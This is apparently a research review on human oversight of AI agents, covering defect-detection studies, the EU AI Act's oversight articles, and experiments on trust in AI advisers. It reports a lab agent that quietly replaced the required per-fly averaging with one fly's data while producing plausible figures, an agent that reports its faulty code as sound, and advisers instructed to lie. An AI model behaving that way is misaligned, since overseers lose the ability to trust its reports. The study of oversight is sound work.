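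*Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes an experiment on real code changes that would address part of the problem. Reviewers would see the change alone, the raw trace, or selected evidence from that trace. The researchers would mainly measure how often reviewers approve incorrect changes, but also how long reviews take and whether reviewers' confidence matches their accuracy.

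## Programmers who missed hidden faults in an agent's finished code

Microsoft's participants had to judge an agent's work largely from its trace, but programmers overseeing a coding agent can also read the finished code and run it on their own examples. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how much these checks help when the code contains a silent defect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%) and were usually confident in code where they had missed one.

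Other researchers expect such results to worsen because they think using agents weakens the skills people need for oversight. The evidence for that is less direct.

### The experiment

The October study had 36 participants with at least basic knowledge of Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, such as one that built class rosters from check-in scans. The researchers controlled the agent's output so that its code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two, and failed visibly in two.

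Participants had to run automatic checks on each function and get a pass before submitting it. Code with a visible failure didn't pass, and a comment explained the problem, but code with a silent defect did pass. According to the instructions, the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could also edit the code, test it with their own inputs and question the agent.

Smart glasses tracked the participants' gaze, a watch recorded heart and breathing measures, and the software logged typing and cursor movements. After each task, the participants rated their confidence in the solution and how thoroughly they had checked it. They worked in two rounds of three tasks and saw the results of the first round before starting the second.

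### How a refund went missing

One function calculated what each club member owed. It was supposed to add approved charges, ignore cancelled ones and subtract refunds, but the faulty version ignored refunds too.

Suppose a participant gets this version. The automatic checks pass, and rerunning the task's example gives the right total. She asks the agent to check its code, and it reports no problems. Then she devises her own test, using a cancelled charge. That is a sensible test of a real requirement, but it can't reveal this defect, as the invented amounts below show.

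| Test | Correct total | Faulty code's total |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of €50 | €50 | €50 |
| Approved charge of €50, cancelled charge of €30 | €50 | €50 |
| Approved charge of €50, refund of €50 | €0 | €50 |

Only a test that includes a refund gives a wrong total. She would then have to notice that €50 is wrong, correct the code and run the test again. She could also find the fault by reading the code.

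This was the easiest of the six silent defects, and 9 of 12 participants fixed it. Only 1 of 12 fixed the hardest, which was in a function that merged overlapping classes in the same room. The code had "<=" where it needed "<", so it merged a class that ended at ten with one that started at ten. To expose the defect, a participant had to think of testing back-to-back classes.

### Where the checking broke down

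Few participants simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the compulsory step. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got, and their counts imply this breakdown of the 43 failures:

| How far the participant got | Unfixed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
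| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Participants mostly struggled to think of the right test. In 34 of the 43 cases, they never produced evidence that could have exposed the fault. When they did produce such evidence, they fixed the fault in 26 of 35 cases.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They got better at recognising a defect when they saw evidence of it, but were no more likely to do extra checking. They may also have chosen better tests, though that change could have been due to chance. After seeing their first results, some had learned to expect hidden faults, and one began to suspect "a trap in the questions". In ordinary work, a programmer may not hear about a missed fault for months.

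### Feeling attentive, acting attentively and catching the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight that people often confuse. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully a programmer thinks she has checked the code. Behavioural oversight is what she visibly does to check it, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether she finds and fixes the fault.

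Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how effective their oversight was. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had left a defect in the code. In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.30 for defects they fixed and 4.12 for those they didn't, and seeing their results barely changed this.

Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing ratings by the same person. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough for the one they fixed. A programmer may therefore learn more by asking "Did I check this code more carefully than usual?" than by asking "Do I feel sure of it?"

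Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. They also spent a larger share of that time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that treated keystrokes as a sign of attention could mistake the most careful reviewers for idle ones. Gaze and the watch's measurements did not reliably predict who would catch a defect.

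A visible failure may have made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence.

Programmers who described themselves as more skilled fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

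The 39% figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The agent's first attempt was also wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, and people usually catch a larger share of faults when faults are common. But participants had nothing at stake, and one said they would have checked more if they had. The study doesn't report how often participants wrongly suspected correct code.

### The argument that using agents makes people worse at overseeing them

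Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say an overseer needs attention, a current picture of what the agent is doing, and enough skill at the underlying task to recognise a mistake, and that working with agents erodes all three.

Some of their evidence on attention concerns AI agents, including reports of approval fatigue and Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews with developers who felt distant from code they hadn't written. One developer had spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Their evidence also includes older research, such as a study of boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles.

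The evidence that skills fade comes almost entirely from tasks other than supervising agents. It includes an observational study of doctors performing colonoscopies after exposure to AI, a review of research on students who use chatbots, and brain recordings that showed reduced connectivity in people writing essays with an AI model. Reduced connectivity during essay writing is also weak evidence that the writer would later miss a fault in someone else's work. The paper relies on first-person accounts for its claims about agents.

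Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If companies train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would weaken scrutiny further. They support this with research on chatbots that flatter their users, but present no case in which the whole loop has occurred.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, came closer to testing the claim about skill. They had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so that they had to write most of the code themselves. The agent group finished faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. When the agent group then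 had to add features without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot group, despite starting from better code.

The students answered most of those questions from memory, which favours people who typed the code. The agent group did worse on three of the four types of question, but not on predicting what would happen to the page if a given piece of code changed, which is arguably the closest to what a reviewer has to work out. The experiment also measured how well people understood one program immediately after making it, not whether a skill they already had was fading.

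Studies of learning with AI have found mixed results. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers did a learning task with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and had not finished the task significantly faster. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a trial with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with the gains mostly among people who asked for explanations. In other trials, with 1,222 people in total, AI help lowered later unaided performance, mostly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. How people use AI seems to matter at least as much as whether they use it. However, participants chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain part of the pattern.

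None of these studies followed people through months of supervising agents to see whether they caught fewer faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who often delegated work to agents did no worse than the rest. This is weak evidence against the argument, and equally weak evidence that practice with agents makes people better at overseeing them, because the sample was small and frequent users may differ in other ways. The link with Python skill supports one premise of the argument, that an overseer needs to know the underlying work.

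### Is it sensible to check less?

Checking everything would waste much of the time that an agent saves. Suppose one function in 20 has a silent defect, and five extra minutes of checking would catch it half the time. Checking all 20 takes 100 minutes and catches half a defect on average, which is 200 minutes per defect caught. That is worthwhile only if a missed defect would take more than 200 minutes to deal with later. If one function in three were faulty, as in the experiment, catching each defect would take only 30 minutes on average. Someone who checks less as agents improve may therefore be making a sound decision.

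Some developers seem to decide this way. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed one who let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Another interviewee read and approved every line when building part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how the code worked.

In a survey of 203 developers that Wu and colleagues published in November, the type of work explained 2.1% of the variation in how much independence developers gave an agent, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. The type of work should matter more if developers match their supervision to the stakes. Most of the variation remained unexplained, so individuals may still have been adjusting in ways that the averages hide. But the 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were more likely than others to approve most types of action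 without close review.

Selective checking also requires knowing which work to check closely. People can often judge how serious a mistake would be, but they are much worse at judging whether the work contains one, if confidence is as uninformative as it was in *Looks Fine to Me*.

Another reply is that experienced users watch differently rather than less, since experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more. In the survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers may have shifted their attention from approving actions to monitoring them, but they haven't tested this. Developers who watch an agent might notice that it has misunderstood how refunds work, but they are much less likely to notice a "<=" in the wrong place.

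Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust their habits in time. The improvement between rounds in *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that people can adapt quickly if they learn what they missed, so the more serious obstacle may be that they usually don't find out.

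### What working developers do

Many developers know that their checking is incomplete. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Half said they sometimes approved code without fully understanding it, because rewriting it would take too long. Agents had reduced the workload for 83% of respondents, yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

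When reviewing code, 63% said they compared it with the requirements, 56% said they inspected the changes themselves, and 38% said they relied on automated tests. These groups overlap. Comparing code with the requirements is the kind of check that could have exposed the missing refund.

In their September study, Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit threads about coding agents. Many developers put their effort into planning, writing down what the agent must not touch and what would count as finished, hoping to have less to correct later. They also had other agents do much of the review, often choosing ones from a different company because they expected those to miss different things. Some ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity, since a single reviewer asked to cover everything tended to give generic advice.

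Park and colleagues chose the threads with the most material on supervision, so the sample probably overrepresents enthusiasts. They did not test whether any of these practices leads to fewer faults.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Deliberate friction makes a person think before she can accept an AI's work. She might have to write down her own answer before seeing the agent's, or name the assumption her approval depends on. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses the main evidence, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 people. Friction changed their behaviour, but it made the system less pleasant to use and didn't affect everyone equally. The experiment concerned individual AI suggestions, not long pieces of work by an agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text into required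 text boxes, and that if deadlines aren't extended, friction may leave less time for the most important cases.

*Looks Fine to Me* suggests that adding friction by telling programmers to check again would probably achieve little, because most of them already made extra checks. A message saying that no test had included a refund would be more useful. Dissanayake and colleagues propose that software point out untested requirements in this way, but they haven't tested the idea.

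Independent tests would help if they covered what the agent had overlooked, but an agent that has misunderstood refunds may write a test with the same misunderstanding. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. People are also poor at reviewing the tests themselves, even though tests are shorter than the code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers short AI-written statements of what a function's result must satisfy. The programmers judged 74% of the correct statements accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance, and they were similarly confident about both. Plain English explanations didn't help overall, and poor ones made people less accurate and more confident.

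That experiment tests one part of agent supervision, but it used small functions and statements mostly from older models. Its result is a reason for someone who knows the requirements to write at least a few tests without looking at the agent's code. None of these studies measured whether writing tests this way catches more silent defects.

Rotation means moving people between tasks, or between working with and without AI, before their attention fades. Mitchell and colleagues support rotation with earlier research on monitoring automated systems, not with a trial on agents. If alertness fades after a single correct result, as *Looks Fine to Me* tentatively suggests, changing tasks every few hours would be too slow to prevent it.

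Regular practice without the agent is also untested as a way to improve oversight, but many developers already do it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. In the threads Park and colleagues studied, one developer periodically rewrote a risky function by hand, "just to keep the map in my head". Skilled Python programmers got better results, so regular practice could plausibly help, but those results don't show how much is enough.

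Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them. This would give overseers the feedback that ordinary work lacks. The rise from 28% to 51% after participants saw their results is the most direct evidence for any of these remedies. But every participant got that feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks.

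## Article 14 of the EU AI Act and who answers for failed oversight

A silent defect that a programmer misses usually harms her employer, but a missed error in an AI system that helps decide who gets a job or a loan harms someone who has no say in how the system is checked. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, legally requires human oversight of such systems. Article 14 lists what an overseer must be able to do, and Article 26 sets out what the organisation using the system must provide. Neither article applies yet, because the EU postponed both in July 2026.

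The main objection to rules of this kind is that an organisation can assign a person to oversee a machine without giving her any real way to prevent harm, and then blame her when something goes wrong.

### Which systems the law covers, and from when

Article 14 covers only "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways for a system to qualify. The first is for regulated products, or their safety components, that need an outside assessment before sale. The second is for uses listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, courts and elections.

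Most of the agents in the earlier cases would fall outside both. Booking a flight and tidying an inbox are not on the list. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg said that the Act does not require people to oversee AI they use privately.

A general-purpose agent is harder to classify because the test is its intended purpose, which the provider (the company that develops and sells the agent) defines in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If these present the agent as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would count those uses as intended and the agent as high-risk. A clause in the terms of service excluding recruitment won't help a provider whose advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. If the provider excludes recruitment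 in all these materials and an employer uses the agent to screen applicants anyway, the employer takes on the provider's legal duties. Enzai, an AI governance company, reads the draft as treating agents that share a job as one system, so dividing the job among several agents makes no difference.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the final guidelines were due by the end of 2026.

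*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the application of Article 14 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An employer could therefore buy a hiring agent in November 2027 and use it without Article 14 applying, at least until its design changes significantly.

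The delay was partly because the technical standards meant to spell out the requirements were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October, lists only one standard as published, which covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems.

### What Article 14 requires of an interface

Suppose an employer uses an agent to read 300 job applications, score them and propose a shortlist of 20, and a recruiter oversees it. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

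The person overseeing a hiring agent must be able to understand the agent's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. She can't learn from an average accuracy figure in a manual that the agent reads scanned CVs badly. The interface could mark scanned CVs and alert her if the agent suddenly rejects twice as many people as usual.

The recruiter must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is probably the weakest requirement, because Skitka's flight simulation showed that awareness offers little protection. A warning above the shortlist might satisfy the wording of Article 14, but the recruiter would probably gain more from having to judge some applications herself before seeing the agent's scores.

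The third requirement is that the overseer can interpret the output correctly. A score of 72 could mean that the applicant meets 72% of the criteria or that she outranks 72% of the other applicants. The interface has to make clear which, and it should link the score to the relevant passages of the application. It also needs to explain symbols, such as the green ticks in Microsoft's third study.

The recruiter must be free to disregard, override or reverse what the agent produces. This is easy with a shortlist that nobody has acted on, but if the agent also sends rejection emails, the interface has to hold them until she has finished her review. If she can accept a score with one click but must write a paragraph to change it, the design pushes her towards accepting it.

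Finally, she must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar control that halts it "in a safe state". Yue could not stop her agent from her phone, so a product like that would fail the requirement to be interruptible. Halting in a safe state is harder. If the recruiter stops the agent after it has sent 140 of 280 rejections, she needs to see who has received one, and the other 140 must stay unsent.

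Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control.

### What the employer owes the overseer

An organisation that uses a high-risk system is its "deployer". According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

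A recruiter with 300 applications to clear by Friday may have the training and authority but not the time. Article 26 doesn't mention time, so she would have to argue that it is part of "necessary support".

The July amendments also weakened a more general duty that covers ordinary agents as well as high-risk ones. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

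### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The companies that built and installed the system then escape blame.

The recruiter could easily end up in this position. Suppose the agent marks down everyone with a career gap, and her screen shows the scores but not what lowered them. She approves the shortlist, a rejected applicant complains, and the record shows that a trained human reviewed the decision.

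Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made a related criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies can then do harm by creating a false sense of security, since an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. Green would shift responsibility to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the plan for public review and approval before adopting it.

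Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it requires effective oversight, and that a person's presence alone isn't enough. If the recruiter cannot find out what a score means, the provider has arguably breached Article 14. If she has no authority to change the score, the employer has breached Article 26. Neither article places any duty on her. Under the draft guidelines quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a provider also cannot reclassify a system as low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

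This is a fair reading of the law, but it answers only part of Green's criticism. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. It sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and it does not itself require evidence that real overseers notice errors. An employer can also still discipline the recruiter, whatever the employer's own duties under the Act.

There is also a philosophical argument against blaming the recruiter. In another talk at the seminar that Langer and colleagues report on, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz hold that effective overseers need enough power over the system, suitable access to information about the situation, and fitting intentions. They argue that someone meets these conditions exactly when she has fitting intentions and is morally responsible. If so, a well-meaning recruiter who lacked the power or information to prevent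 the harm was not morally responsible for it, and it makes more sense to ask who left her without that power or information.

### One fly in place of the group

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to describe what overseers need in practice. The laboratory's biologists and computer scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex carry out routine research tasks.

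One task used tracking data from videos of fruit flies near a small light that switched on and off. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and off. The laboratory normally calculates each fly's average speeds first, then averages those across the group. The agent produced a tidy file, and its final figures fell within the margin the test allowed. The scientists at first thought it had succeeded.

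The team reviewed how the agent had reached its figures and found that it had skipped the calculation for each fly. Instead, it had picked one fly with a lot of labelled data and used that fly's speeds for the whole group. This fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer was "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

In an invented example, five flies move at 4, 7, 10, 13 and 17 millimetres per second, an average of 10.2. An agent that uses only the third fly reports 10, which looks fine. If it uses only the fifth fly in the next experiment, it reports 17, which is 67% too high.

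The number here was right even though the method was bad, so nobody could have found the problem by checking the answer. This differs from Microsoft's aquarium task, where a sensible method made a wrong number hard to notice.

Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight. Knowledge means understanding what an agent can do and how it tends to fail. Observation means seeing enough of its steps and assumptions. Control means being able to direct it, for example by restricting its tools or data. Intervention means stepping in soon enough to fix a problem. The scientists knew enough to recognise a bad method and had the records to observe it, so they could reject the result, but only after the agent had finished.

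Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. Yet Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed mostly emphasised intervention and sometimes control. They suggest this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

By that measure, Article 14 is better balanced than many products. Its first three requirements mostly concern knowledge and observation, so an agent that offered only approval prompts and a stop button would not meet them. But none of the five requirements mentions letting the overseer set limits before the system starts, which is a large part of what Passi and Singh mean by control. The deleted inbox and database suggest that such limits are often the most dependable protection.

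Passi and Singh want builders and deployers to share responsibility for oversight. An organisation should decide in advance who may halt an agent, withdraw its access or order a rerun, and treat that work as part of their job. It should also secure the right to see the relevant logs before it adopts an agent, so that an investigation doesn't depend on the seller's goodwill.

The fieldwork shows that a correct answer can hide a bad method, but not how often this happens. The scientists were deliberately testing agents, so they had more reason than most users to examine the records. Passi also co-wrote the interview study of 17 developers and the paper arguing that oversight degrades the overseer, so the three works are not fully independent.

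### Eight tutors and a statistics assistant

Even an overseer with enough time and authority may find the work pointless. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors at a German university for three months. Their job included overseeing an AI learning assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

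After six weeks, the tutors described the work as boring and repetitive. They couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect, and they disagreed about what the assistant should be doing. They had few complaints about the workload itself. One tutor objected that the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

In week nine, the researchers added several features to the interface. They also rewrote the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' feedback, mainly to keep its explanations short and make its hints give away less.

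The most popular feature was a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review, for instance by length. Seven of the eight valued it, and it made the work less monotonous. A page for sharing interesting conversations gave them a sense of community. Tutors also liked receiving comments on their feedback, though they wanted comments more often. In questionnaires, seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes, and the eighth reported no difference.

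The tutors' feedback had little effect for the interface to show. The researchers had used it to change the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check the feedback's quality before exposing students to the results. At the end, all eight tutors still said the impact of their feedback was unclear. A new feature let them message a student directly, which made some interventions more targeted, but by then the student had already read the assistant's answer. In Article 14's terms, the tutors could comment on the output but had little power to override it.

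The interface also could not determine what a good answer was. One tutor realised they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues argue that software can display a standard and show where tutors disagree, but that someone in charge has to choose the standard and take responsibility for it. Otherwise, whichever tutor opens the conversation makes the decision.

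The study had eight people, no comparison group and only about three weeks with the new interface, so it is better at identifying problems than at measuring improvements. It also measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. A tutor who enjoys choosing conversations might choose the interesting ones and miss a dull one with a serious error.

### How an organisation could test its oversight

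Langer and colleagues suggest measuring how often overseers detect and override wrong outputs, whether they follow the agreed procedure, and how results change over the long term. An employer could measure detection by planting known errors, as researchers did when they added test cases to a hospital's breast screening.

The employer would first have to define an error, a step the tutors' university had left open. The definition could be "the agent rejected someone who meets every stated requirement", but not "the agent rejected someone promising". The employer could then mix invented applicants with the real ones, so that nobody loses a job because of the test, and include some wrong rejections in the agent's output. It would record how many of these the recruiters caught, how many sound decisions they overturned, and whether their corrections took effect before any email went out.

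The test has to run for a while to give a useful answer. If recruiters catch 28 of 40 planted errors, the catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 55% and 82%. Planting errors more often would produce results sooner, but people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, so the result would probably overstate the true rate. With one planted error in every 100 decisions, a recruiter who reviews 200 decisions a week would take 20 weeks to see 40 of them. Five recruiters together could do it in four weeks.

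Some planted errors should combine a correct result with a faulty method. For example, the agent might give an applicant the right score after reading only the first page of the CV. The employer should also test the stop button by asking a recruiter, without warning, to halt the agent mid-job and then list what it has already done.

The employer may also want to check what the overseer adds to other safeguards. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people added almost nothing to automated review. If recruiters add as little, the employer may need to give them a different task, such as choosing the criteria the agent applies.

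Records make it possible to investigate real failures as well as planted ones. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. It asks whether the hospital could show six months later what the clinician saw, which version of the model was running and what confidence score it gave. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs that the system generates automatically, but these may not include what was on the overseer's screen.

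With such a record, the employer can work out why an error got past a recruiter. If the screen didn't show the problem, the interface needs changing. If she saw it but didn't understand it, she may need training or a clearer explanation. If she objected and her manager overruled her, she lacked authority. An employer that instead ranks recruiters by the share of errors they catch would be blaming them for faults that only the employer or the provider can fix.

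## Trust in an assistant that is always right or always wrong

People who ask an AI assistant for advice rarely get clear feedback on whether it was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test how much this matters. People discussed reasoning questions with an adviser that had been right every time, half the time or never. They learned to discount a bad AI adviser only when they saw the correct answer after each conversation.

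### How the experiments worked

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water (it falls). Students got about half the questions right, no better than guessing.

They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a messaging window, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually an AI model that was told to defend a particular answer and was allowed to lie. On the first four questions, it established a track record by defending the correct answer always, half the time or never. It agreed with the participant's original answer on two of the four, so people could not judge it by how often it agreed with them. On the fifth question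 it always disagreed, and Jones and colleagues recorded whether the participant switched.

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the second, another 128 students were not shown it and had only the conversations to judge by.

Because those two experiments ran at different times, the third randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder by using a fifth question that the student had answered correctly and with near certainty. About half of these students saw only the assistant's answer, without an argument, to separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the argument. The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. Its participants were 263 adults recruited online, who made the decisions and always received feedback.

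The table gives the share of people who switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: question the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: question the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: question the student was sure about, conversations only | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
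| 3: question the student was sure about, conversations only | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, so it does not show that people prefer a bad adviser. It fits the second experiment, where the adviser's record made no detectable difference. Even with feedback, 61% of the students in the first experiment followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. About 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were.

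The 67% is less reassuring than it looks, because in the third experiment the assistant's fifth answer was always wrong and the student's was always right. The students who had correctly learned that their assistant was reliable were therefore the ones who most often gave up a correct answer because of its advice.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

How often people follow advice doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures. Both require the person to answer first without the assistant, and exclude cases where the assistant then gives the same answer, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on it.

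- Relative AI reliance is the number of times a person who started wrong switched to correct advice, divided by the number of times they started wrong and received correct advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the number of times a person who started right kept their answer against wrong advice, divided by the number of times they started right and received wrong advice.

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 20 two-choice questions with an assistant's help. On ten questions the assistant agrees with them, and eight of those shared answers are right. It disagrees with them on the other ten and is right on five of those. Alone, Ana, Ben and the assistant would each score 13 out of 20.

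| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Started wrong, accepted correct advice | 5 of 5 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Started right, rejected wrong advice | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Switched to the assistant's answer when it disagreed | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Final answers right | 17 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Ana and Ben follow the assistant equally often, and both might rate their trust in it at 5 out of 7. But Ana can tell good advice from bad and gains four correct answers, while Ben gains nothing. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the assistant together do better than either would alone, which is true only of Ana.

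Trust scores don't reflect such differences in real data either. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were fake, and showed half of them which words had influenced the AI's verdict. This raised acceptance of correct advice from 30% to 39%, while rejection of wrong advice stayed at about 70%. The average trust rating barely changed, from 4.45 to 4.40 out of 7.

Even a score for appropriate reliance can mislead if it merges the two measures. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%). Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found no agreement on which measure to use. Interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven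 studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

Both measures can be worked out from the last question of Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, where the adviser was right about half the time. People who started wrong accepted correct advice from the AI 78% of the time, and from another person 65% of the time. People who started right rejected the AI's wrong advice only 37% of the time, but rejected a person's 67% of the time. The AI was more persuasive in both cases, and much of its advantage came from persuading people of things that were false. (The difference between the AI's 15-point advantage for true answers and the human advisers' 32-point one could still be chance.)

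Across the five conversations, people ended up agreeing with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. These figures include questions where the adviser agreed with them from the start.

### Why trust started high and was slow to fall

In the fourth experiment, people sided with the AI in 83% of first conversations where it disagreed with them, before it had any record, compared with 50% for human advisers. Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and to trust the assistant more as it proved reliable. After four correct answers, the AI's rate was 90%, but this rise could be due to chance. A fairer comparison, which matched how often the adviser was right, found a rise from 74% to 90%, so a good record probably helps somewhat. Errors had a clearer effect. In the first experiment, the rate for the adviser that was never right fell from 56% to 35%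 over four questions.

Starting with high trust is reasonable on questions like these, because someone who does no better than chance on physics puzzles should usually defer to an AI model that is good at them. The experiments don't establish where the trust came from, but 94% of the people who had an AI adviser in the fourth experiment recognised that it was an AI, so their past experience with such systems may have contributed.

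Trust also did not fall among people who got no feedback, which is harder to explain because they often resisted the false claims. In the third experiment, students without feedback came to agree with the assistant in 81% of early disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But those who had resisted several false claims were no more sceptical on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Such caution has some basis, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

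Sometimes people recognised that an adviser was unreliable but followed its advice anyway. In the first experiment, students rated the adviser that was never right at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them still switched to its final answer. They were unsure whether it was making honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

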